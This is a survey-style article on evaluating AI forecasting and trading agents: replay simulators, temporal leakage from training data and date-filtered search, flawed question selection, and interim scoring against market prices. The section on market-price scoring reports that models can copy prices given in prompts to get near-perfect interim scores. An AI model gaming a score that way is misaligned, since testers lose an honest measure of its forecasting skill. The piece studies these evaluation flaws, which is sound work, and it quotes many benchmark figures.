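Arora and Malpani gave three agents $1,000 per episode and let them act every five minutes. One used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. Another followed Bollinger Bands, an old rule for buying when a price is unusually low compared with its recent average and selling when it is unusually high. The third traded at random.

| Agent | Contracts traded | Bitcoin price | New York temperature | College football | NFL game | Total |
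|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | 714 | +$64.10 | +$0.87 | $0.00 | +$1.71 | +$66.68 |
| Random | 83 | −$2.89 | −$0.75 | +$0.62 | −$2.11 | −$5.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2,077 | −$64.79 | +$7.49 | −$34.07 | −$19.25 | −$110.62 |

Almost all of the Bollinger profit comes from one episode, and the random agent lost little mainly because it traded little. The replay is deterministic, so anyone can reproduce these figures by repeating the same actions, but four episodes are far too few to rank the agents. The simulator also leaves out delays in placing orders and other traders' reactions to those orders.

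### When the agent asks for something nobody recorded

A forecasting agent can search for anything, and no tester can record the results of every possible search. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) therefore doesn't let the agent choose the searches. For 150 questions from prediction markets, a separate language model wrote up to four searches every two days, plus up to two follow-ups, and sent them to four commercial search services. Tao and colleagues saved the 131,000 results while the questions were still open, then showed them to each forecasting model in date order once the outcomes were known.

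Fixed evidence lets testers change one component of an agent at a time. Removing Gemini 3.8 Flash's notes and previous forecasts nearly doubled the average change in its forecast from one date to the next, from 0.045 to 0.084, but its final Brier score worsened only from 0.218 to 0.230. Switching the search service changed the final Brier score by as much as 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by 0.027 when all used the same service. If each model had used its own search service, the ranking might have reflected differences between the services more than differences between the models.

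Because of this control, the test can't measure how well an agent searches, which seems to matter a great deal. When Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market price most, the most common cause was a public fact missing from the search results the forecasting models read. Usually another search service had returned it, or the model that wrote the searches had never looked for it. Testing a different way of choosing searches requires a new live recording.

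A larger archive gives agents more freedom. *FutureSim* (2026) lets them search 7.36 million news articles freely while it replays 88 days of news. It blocks access to the web, so an agent still can't look up a company's accounts or a sports table unless a news article reported them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive with live web search. This lets agents look for almost anything, but the testers have to screen out pages that reveal what happened next.

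## Replaying the past to models that may already know it

Even if a replay hides later prices from an agent, the agent's model may have learned them in training. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a 2019 headline about Google's plan to publish its third-quarter results the next day. The headline is neither good nor bad news for shareholders, because it gives no hint of the results. But a model trained on reports of the poor results may call it bad news. An agent that then sold Google shares would make a profit in the replay that it could not have made in 2019.

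Even if the prices, fees and holdings in this replay were all correct, the profit would not measure skill because of *temporal leakage*, which occurs when information from after the date of a replayed decision reaches the agent. Tests on copied websites and code repositories have a narrower version of this problem. A model may have seen the solution to a particular task, but testers can write a new task. In a replay, any article from after the replayed date may give away the outcome, even if it doesn't mention the test.

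### How later information reaches the agent

Leaks can come from training data, search results or the choice of questions, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

Testers usually guard against leaks from training data by asking only about events after the model's stated training cutoff. These dates are unreliable. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model's usual answer is that it has no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November, which officials had announced only a week beforehand. (The model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.)

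Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers. A cutoff may cover only the main training data and leave out examples of users' preferences that the developer collected later. The release date is a safer limit, since most models don't change after it.

An agent that researches its forecasts may also find the answer online. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020. The top result had the wrong date. Another explained how the Electoral College works, a topic related to that search mainly because of the events of 6 January 2021. Even with a perfect date filter, old articles can therefore leak information, because today's search engine ranks them.

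In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model grade roughly 100 pages per question. About a third of the pages contained later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with strong evidence about the outcome, and 41% had one that revealed it. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

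One question, which opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023. They also included a 2016 article that contained nothing new but appeared beside a link about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there was none.

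To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues selected 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which at least one Google result revealed the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without any pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. It scored 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given only strongly leaking ones. An ordinary test would probably show a smaller effect, because many questions have no page that reveals the answer, and an agent has to find the few leaking pages among dozens of clean ones. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

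The choice of questions can leak information even if the agent has no search tool and no memory of the outcome. For example, testers in 2025 might ask an agent to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because testers need to know the outcome already and could not have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using a question only if testers could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and 10% in another, broke this rule.

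Questions written from later news can also hint at their answers. One dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset correctly.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

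Testers often check for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that lower scores after the cutoff don't necessarily mean the model remembered the earlier outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a live forecasting test. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, so that it could not have memorised the answers. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared its Brier score in each half with that of crowd or market forecasts. Relative to these forecasts, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Testers who relied on the usual check would have wrongly concluded that these four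 models had memorised the answers.

The likely cause is that a model has a lot of information about the months just before its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast the following weeks but becomes less useful with time. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period to compare. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. Memorised outcomes can't explain the original differences, but changes in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy might also account for some of them.

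They then prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. Let m be the average Brier score that testers observe for questions from a given date. Let m₀ be the honest score, which the model would get by using only legitimate information, and let L be the improvement due to leakage. A lower Brier score is better, so

m = m₀ − L,

where L is at least zero before the cutoff and exactly zero after it. The *inflation* B is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff. The theorem states that the forecasts, outcomes and dates are consistent with every value of B from zero up to the average of 1 − m over those questions.

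For any number t between 0 and 1, the honest score before the cutoff could have been m + t(1 − m), with leakage lowering it by t(1 − m). The result is m, the score the testers observed, so every choice of t fits the data equally well. Asking more questions improves the estimate of m but gives no information about t.

Suppose a model's Brier score, where lower is better, averages 0.15 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Without leakage, the model may have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions too, in which case leakage improved its score by 0.05. There may also have been no leakage, if the model had more background knowledge of the earlier period. In theory, leakage could have improved the score by as much as 0.85, but the model would then have to be confidently wrong about every question without it. Even if the model would do no worse without leakage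 than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, the improvement could be anything from 0 to 0.10, so the model could be a good forecaster or no better than a coin. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since the earlier questions may have been harder.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Let h be the model's honest forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y:

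p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining error is p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). If the honest squared error is b = (h − y)², the squared error with leakage is (1 − w)²b, and the gain is

b − (1 − w)²b = b · w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without knowing the outcome, and the event happens. Then b = (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. A model that fully remembers the outcome forecasts 100%, scores 0 and gains 0.36. With w = 0.5, it forecasts 70%, scores 0.09 and gains 0.27, which is 75% of the full gain. With w = 0.3, it still gets 51% of the full gain.

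If the honest forecast had been 90%, b would be 0.01, and even perfect memory could gain at most that much. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that the training data covered well. The formula leaves out misleading leaks, such as a false rumour from after the replayed date. It also assumes that forecasts are scored by squared error. If each task is instead scored as a success or failure, half the leaked signal yields only half the full gain.

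Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of the language model Qwen3.5-35B on the same text, about 95 million tokens, mixed with artificial news articles about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same articles, except that the outcomes were included for only one copy. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. The copy that saw the outcomes had no significant advantage on questions without articles, an advantage of about 0.01 in Brier score with one article, and 0.063 with 64. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and compared the formula's predictions with the results for 16 and 64 articles. The predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten comparisons, but the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

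### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

Testers can't detect the inflation from scores alone, but they could, for example, compare scores just before and after the cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge becomes outdated gradually, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the score without leakage would change smoothly over time, a sudden jump in the Brier score at the cutoff measures the leakage just before it.

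This works only if the stated cutoff is right and nothing else changes abruptly on that date. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, where there may be less of it because articles about the latest events have had little time to enter the training data. The jump also shrinks if an election held after the cutoff was practically decided before it, because the model can legitimately forecast the result.

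The jump can also be too large. In the experiment with planted articles, the jump was 0.052, but the average inflation on the questions with articles was 0.024. In 83% of cases the articles reported that an event had not happened, so the model learned to favour "no". This did little harm before the cutoff but hurt the model's performance afterwards, when more of the events happened.

Another option is to use a control model that has not memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same two sets. The control's change of 0.02 is due to recency and differences between the questions, so the inflation is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the tested model's corrected score before the cutoff is 0.18.

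The calculation assumes that, without leakage, the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the control needs an earlier cutoff to avoid leakage, so its knowledge may already be outdated while the other model's is still fresh. A weak control may also have little recent knowledge to lose, which would make the estimated inflation too large.

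The table summarises what Zhang and Stadie found. Positive numbers indicate leakage.

| Comparison | Models | Estimated leakage | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff, relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant | 0.053 to 0.111 |
| Jump at the cutoff, relative to live forecasts by related models | GPT-5.5 | +0.078, significant | Not given |
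| Change over time, relative to GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M3 | −0.034 to +0.020, none significantly positive | 0.046 to 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff on programming problems | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.0 and +9.5 percentage points, both significant | Not given |

The live forecasts came from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, which answered ForecastBench questions before anyone knew the outcomes. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 are worse references because their cutoffs are in January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes as GPT-5.5. But the estimate for GPT-5.5 uses only 60 questions from before its cutoff, and similar calculations at dates without a cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048.

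The null results in the third row are weaker evidence. The developer of Qwen3.5 gives its cutoff only as 2026, so Zhang and Stadie compared scores before and after July 2025, which probably fell within the model's training period. Their comparison would have missed any leakage that was equally large in both periods. The estimate for Qwen3.5 also depended heavily on the control model, rising from 0.020 with GPT-5 to 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

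These tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst models in *ForecastGym*. A leak too small to detect could therefore easily change a ranking.

### Checking the agent's reasons

Testers can check the reasons an agent gives, rather than its scores, for information from after the forecast date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into individual claims and search for the date each one first became public. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the date of the forecast.

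They weight each claim by its *Shapley value*, the average amount it adds to the prediction score across every order in which the claims could be added. Suppose claim A alone raises the score by 10, claim B alone by 20, and both together by 40. A adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 15. B adds 20 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 25. If only B leaks, the leaked share is 25/40, or 62.5%.

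Their forecasting system, TimeSPEC, runs a similar check while the agent works. It drafts a forecast using date-filtered search, removes leaked claims, searches for replacements and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,942 questions that resolved before the training cutoffs of three models and 827 that resolved after them. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-35B, where accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score.

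| Method | Leaked share, older questions | Accuracy, older questions | Leaked share, newer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later information | 5.2% | 80.5% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus a self-review | 1.6% | 79.9% | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 85.4% | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9% | 3.7% |

The models could not have memorised the outcomes of the newer questions, so nearly all of the 16.7% must have come from search results. The corresponding figures for Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 17.0% and 18.5%, which is consistent with the audit by El Lahib and colleagues.

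But an agent may remember an outcome without mentioning it. It could recall that a bill passed, forecast 85%, and explain the number with opinion polls from before the vote. Each claim would pass the check, but the forecast would still depend on leaked information. The self-review may have had this problem, since it cut the leaked share by more than two thirds but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Either the leaked claims had contributed little, or the model removed the revealing reasons and kept its conclusion. TimeSPEC does not rule this out either, because a language model with the same memory still makes the final forecast.

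### Restricting what the agent can find

Wang and colleagues combine a news archive with live web search and try to stop leaks before they reach the agent. Their test, FABench, poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The archive holds about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had saved by that date, along with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then. It ranks search results using word statistics from these pages alone, so later events can't affect the order.

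For live search, a language model reviews each page and withholds it if it contains later information or if its timing is unclear. The model receives neither the question nor the answer, since a filter that has the answer may remove an old forecast just for being right. The filter in another test, Agentic Time Machine, did this to a prediction of award nominations published two days before the announcement.

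FABench's reviewer withheld 16.0% of the pages in 302,561 reviews. When Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found only 14 that had passed the first time but seemed to contain later information. But both reviews used the same model, so they may miss the same leaks. The archive provides stronger evidence because it can't return later pages. Agents using only the archive got about four fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and the web together, so leaked pages can't explain most of the benefit of research.

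An archive cannot remove what a model learned in training, so all the questions date from after the models' cutoffs. But five of the eight main models have no published cutoff, and seven came out after 1 July. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models seems to know the outcomes, because the best score without research was only 55.0 on the Brier Index. This index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so forecasting 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

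That score rules out a good memory of the outcomes but not a faint one. Suppose a model would answer 50% to every question without leaked information, and the leak moves each forecast a tenth of the way towards the truth. By the formula above, its Brier score is 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.2025, which is 55.0 on the index. Claude Opus 5.5, the model with this score, also has the latest published cutoff of the eight, June 2026. The scores alone can't show whether its small lead is due to skill, recency or leakage.

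FABench also guards against questions that reveal their answers. For example, one question is whether UK economic growth will exceed the previous quarter's 0.6%. A fixed rule sets that threshold from figures already public on 1 July. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that language models wrote some questions when the outcomes were already visible.

### Hiding names and limiting training data

If a model can't tell which company a text describes, it may be unable to recall what happened to it. Glasserman and Lin tested this with GPT-3.5 on two sets of about 129,000 and 182,000 news headlines. They replaced the names of companies and their products with "Blahblahblah", asked the model whether each headline was good or bad news, and simulated buying or selling the company's shares for a day based on its answer.

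Hiding the names raised returns for the years that the training data covered, although Glasserman and Lin had expected it to lower them. They attribute this to a *distraction effect*, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with how it judges the headline. For instance, Google did well in 2019, so a model might call any headline about Google from that year good news. The difference in returns was not significant for headlines from after the cutoff.

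Hiding names and numbers can also remove useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, note that a plan to lay off 10,000 employees may be a bad sign for a failing retailer but a good one for a profitable technology company. Once anonymized, the two announcements look the same. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the chance of a credit-rating downgrade within a year. All the transcripts in the main test dated from after the model's cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. The original transcripts still gave better predictions than the anonymized ones. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of people and companies, recovered part of the loss.

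The two studies used different models, and only Glasserman and Lin left numbers in place. Together they show that the change in score from hiding names can't be used to measure leakage. The score may fall because the test has lost genuine information, or rise because the names had distracted the model more than leakage had helped it. Hiding names may also fail to prevent recall, since Wu and colleagues cite research that found models can often identify the company and date from the rest of the text.

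A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text written before a certain date. Its training can't have included later events if the texts are dated correctly. But, as Zhang and Stadie point out, its score doesn't show how well an existing frontier model forecasts. It is also a poor control for a long replay, because its training data would have to end before the first question, and the model would then be too outdated to resemble the one under test.

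### Live tests and corrected replays

Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard, because nobody can leak an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Zhang and Stadie also prefer live testing when testers can wait, but they argue that replays are still useful if testers have a sound reference for correcting them.

Their results support using such a reference to detect severe leakage more than to correct scores. They found the documented leakage in programming problems, but in tests with planted leaks, the jump at the cutoff was about twice the true inflation. The method also accounts only for what a model learned in training. If an agent can search the web, or if the choice of questions reveals the answers, the corrected score still overstates its ability.

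Testers can avoid most of these problems without a live test by replaying only events that happened after the model's release. The training data can't contain the outcomes, and a frozen archive keeps them out of the search results. A model released in September 2026 could be tested in December on three months of events, as long as the testers chose the questions without regard to the outcomes. They would need new events for every new model, so old scores would not be directly comparable with new ones.

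Replays of older events are more useful for comparing two scaffolds around the same model than for comparing different models, because both scaffolds use a model with the same memory of those events. Even then, a scaffold may score higher only because it prompts the model to recall more. Showing different models the same events removes much of the luck from the comparison, but not the difference in what they remember, which often favours the model with the later training cutoff.

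## Outcomes that arrive late

A coding agent can edit a file, run the project's tests and find out within minutes whether it has fixed the bug. If it hasn't, it can try again before handing in the patch, and the tester can score the patch just as quickly. But if an agent forecasts in September who will win an election in November, both the agent and its tester have to wait until the election to find out whether the forecast was right.

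A late outcome can delay both the tester, who needs it to calculate a score, and the agent, which needs it to learn. A test can have either delay without the other. If an agent forecasts next year's inflation once and then stops, the tester has to wait a year to score it, but the agent has no more decisions to make. In a replay of share prices, the tester has the whole record from the start, but the agent still has to choose Tuesday's portfolio before it can tell whether Monday's was wise.

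### ForecastBench's rounds

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a live test in which agents receive a new set of questions every two weeks. *Market questions* come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *Dataset questions* combine a template with a regularly updated data source. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

A program draws ForecastBench's questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records the current market price or data value for each. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the questions appear at midnight UTC on the due date, and agents have until the end of that day to submit. An agent gives one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

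Many market questions stay open for months. In the original design, Karger and colleagues score them every night until they resolve, using the previous day's market price in place of the outcome. If an agent forecast 40% and the price now implies 55%, the interim score is (0.40 − 0.55)² = 0.0225. The final score will be much worse either way, at 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. If the price c is the event's true probability, the earlier formula gives a forecast p an expected Brier score of (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Here that is 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.27, and the interim score includes only the first term.

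### When a yes can arrive before a no

Scoring only the questions that have resolved can reward the wrong agent. Suppose that on 1 January two agents answer 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of December?" Each event has a 40% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. One agent correctly forecasts 40% for every question, and the other forecasts 90%.

By the end of June, about 20 of the events have happened, and their questions have resolved as yes. None has resolved as no, because the other 80 or so events still have six months to happen. A well-informed market would now price each of those at about 25%, since about 20 of them will still happen.

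| Forecast | Brier score in June, resolved questions only | Brier score in June, with market prices for open questions | Final Brier score in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The overconfident agent looks nearly perfect in June if testers score only the resolved questions. Also scoring the open questions against their market prices puts the agents in the right order, with the right gap of 0.25. Both interim scores are still 0.15 too low because they leave out the c(1 − c) term, so testers shouldn't compare one agent's June score with another's December score.

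This bias affects real data. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when various developments in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. Developments that were running late could not yet appear among the resolved questions, so the early resolutions don't show that AI was moving faster than people expected. A fairer check includes the open questions. Forecasters had given four of the 41 questions a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by then, and one of those four had, roughly as predicted.

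The safest remedy, as with replayed questions, is to leave a question out until testers could have confirmed either answer. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) excluded 35 events from its Metaculus data for this reason. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid the problem because a 30-day question resolves after 30 days whatever the answer is. The bias can return if testers later group questions by how long the event took to happen, since the quick group will contain the events that came surprisingly early. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then looks miscalibrated within each group.

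Some scoring rules give agents a reason to exploit early resolution. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses sites that average a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance afterwards, but the question stays open for 52 weeks unless the event happens. If it happens, the forecast p from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, p counts for only 2/52 of the score. The part of the expected score that depends on p is

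0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest when p is about 74%, although the true probability is 10%. Dividing by the full 52 weeks in both cases would make 10% the best forecast again.

### Scoring against the market price

An interim score based on prices measures how closely an agent agrees with the market. Paleka and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore get the best possible score on open questions by looking up the price. ForecastBench includes the price in some prompts, and some models copy it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

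While a question is open, an agent that copies the market price can also outscore one that forecasts more accurately. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80% but the market prices it at 55%. If the interim score is the squared difference between forecast and price, where lower is better, an agent that forecasts 80% scores 0.0625 and one that copies the price scores 0. Once the question resolves, their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.2225, which puts the more accurate agent ahead.

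For most agents this hardly matters, because they are less accurate than the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, using only resolved questions. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of the entries. No entry was significantly more accurate than the price after Dominus corrected for the 527 comparisons. An agent's distance from the price is therefore usually a reasonable guide to its eventual accuracy.

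The market price is a poor guide for scoring the few forecasters who may be able to improve on it. On 57 resolved questions, superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the price (lower is better). *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its own system scored 0.075 and the price 0.096 on another set of ForecastBench questions. If these forecasters had been scored against the price, each departure from it would have counted against them until the price moved toward their forecast.

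Market prices are also closer to the outcome on some questions than on others. The market's Brier score was 0.077 in Dominus's data but 0.187 in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on 1,367 events. If prices are accurate probabilities, 0.077 is typical of events priced near 8% or 92%, and 0.187 is typical of events priced near 25% or 75%. For the less certain events, an agent's forecast can match the price exactly and still be far from the outcome.

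### Checking whether forecasts fit together

If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, nobody has to wait for the election to see that something is wrong. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 contract on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability r, their measure is

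−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

This is zero when p and r add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the paper treats that value as the threshold for failing.

They tried ten such checks on models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. The best check required the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. Inconsistency on this check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and at 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to be slightly less accurate.

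Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models do better at most things. Even error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. A model's forecasts can also be consistent but uninformative. A model that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites, though it fails the check on conditional probabilities because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy.

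Newer agents rarely fail simple logical checks, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, uses a looser test in which a language model reviews related forecasts, corrects implausible combinations and records how far it moved each probability. For example, an agent might give Russia an 8% chance of invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of invading Austria. These numbers are logically consistent, but they imply about an 88% chance that Austria would be invaded if any of those countries were.

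Across nine agents, the ranking by these corrections had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by accuracy. The corrections also found statistically significant differences in 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for Brier scores on 1,430 questions. But a measure that separates more pairs isn't necessarily more accurate, since the length of the agents' answers might separate all 36. The size of a correction may also partly reflect how much an agent disagrees with the reviewing model. FutureSearch argues that the method should work for questions decades ahead, but its evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

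### Questions that resolve within weeks

Testers can shorten the wait by asking about the near future. Metaculus (2026), for instance, runs a fortnightly contest for forecasting bots alongside its seasonal tournament. Short-term questions have real outcomes, so an agent can't do well just by copying a price or being consistent. But they mostly test an agent's knowledge of the present situation and how quickly it tends to change. In September 2025, one ForecastBench question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. An agent that always predicts no change does well on such questions, but would do much worse on the same questions about 2035.

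New models appear on ForecastBench's leaderboard only after 50 days. Dominus cites a Forecasting Research Institute analysis in which the stability of the market rankings levelled off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and roughly 70% of the top quarter kept their place after 50 days. Early results are therefore useful, but it is still uncertain which model leads.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, attributes the change to noise in a small sample rather than to longer-term questions being harder.

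Some evidence suggests that a longer horizon can expose a weakness. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compared two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8 on questions that had already resolved. The scaffolds tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, one had a Brier score of 0.154, while the other stayed at about 0.145. The difference has a p-value of 0.03, but it is one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a test limited to one month would have missed it.

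### How long a model stays current

GPT-5 was first entered in ForecastBench on 31 August 2025. Its 7-day forecasts came due on 7 September, and Bastani and colleagues planned to add it to the leaderboard on 20 October, after the 50-day wait. Until then, the best language model on the leaderboard was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

GPT-5's 90-day forecasts came due on 29 November 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 earlier that month. Its one-year forecasts came due on 31 August 2026, by which time FutureSearch had tested GPT-5.5. Its ten-year forecasts will come due in August 2035. Other developers also replace their models quickly. For example, the training cutoffs of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are only a month apart.

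A live test can thus measure within about two months how well a new model forecasts the next few weeks. By the time the test has measured how well the model forecasts the next year, most users will probably have moved on to a newer one. Long-range questions are still worth asking, because only their outcomes can show whether the quicker measures picked the right models.

### Deciding again before knowing

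Within seconds of placing an order, a trading agent can learn whether it went through, at what price and for what fee. This *execution feedback* is similar to the result of a code test, since it shows whether a particular command worked. To judge whether the trade was a good idea, the agent also needs *portfolio feedback*, the later change in the value of its holdings. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems, and only 47 came with a description of how orders were executed, so readers often can't tell what execution feedback an agent could have received.

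Suppose an agent buys a share because it expects the company to report good results in six weeks. The price falls the next day, and the agent has to decide whether to sell. By the time the results come out, it will have made about 30 daily decisions and may have changed its holding several times. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of those decisions contributed to the final gain.

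Luck makes outcomes harder to interpret. A trading rule that beats the market by an average of 0.1 percentage points a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1 point, would be excellent, worth about 25 points a year. Over five days, its expected advantage is 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.2 points, so it falls behind the market in about 41% of weeks. An agent that drops any rule that trails the market for a week would probably soon drop this one.

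Profits also depend on more than accurate forecasting. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market (0.184 versus 0.187), but its simulated bets returned an average of 94 cents per dollar.

*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to help an agent learn from this kind of feedback. Each day, the system records the agent's portfolio and its reasons for the weight of each share, and later adds the outcomes, including the returns on the portfolio and every share. After a fixed number of trading days, a second language model reads these records and rewrites the agent's instructions. For example, if the agent had repeatedly bought shares because of news without checking how prices had reacted, the new instructions might require that check.

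The reasons help because returns alone can't distinguish a careful but unlucky decision from a careless one. They are not proof, however, since the second model also has the outcome of each trade and may rate sound reasoning as faulty when the trade lost money.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5-mini on fifteen US shares. The table shows returns for three of the months they tested.

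| Agent | January 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, fixed instructions | 1.89% | −5.06% | 4.15% |
| No tools, rewritten instructions | 1.82% | −7.58% | 3.80% |
| Tools, fixed instructions | 3.30% | −4.71% | 4.86% |
| Tools, rewritten instructions (EvolveTrade) | 5.10% | −6.60% | 6.84% |
| Buying and holding the shares | 4.11% | −2.48% | 5.79% |

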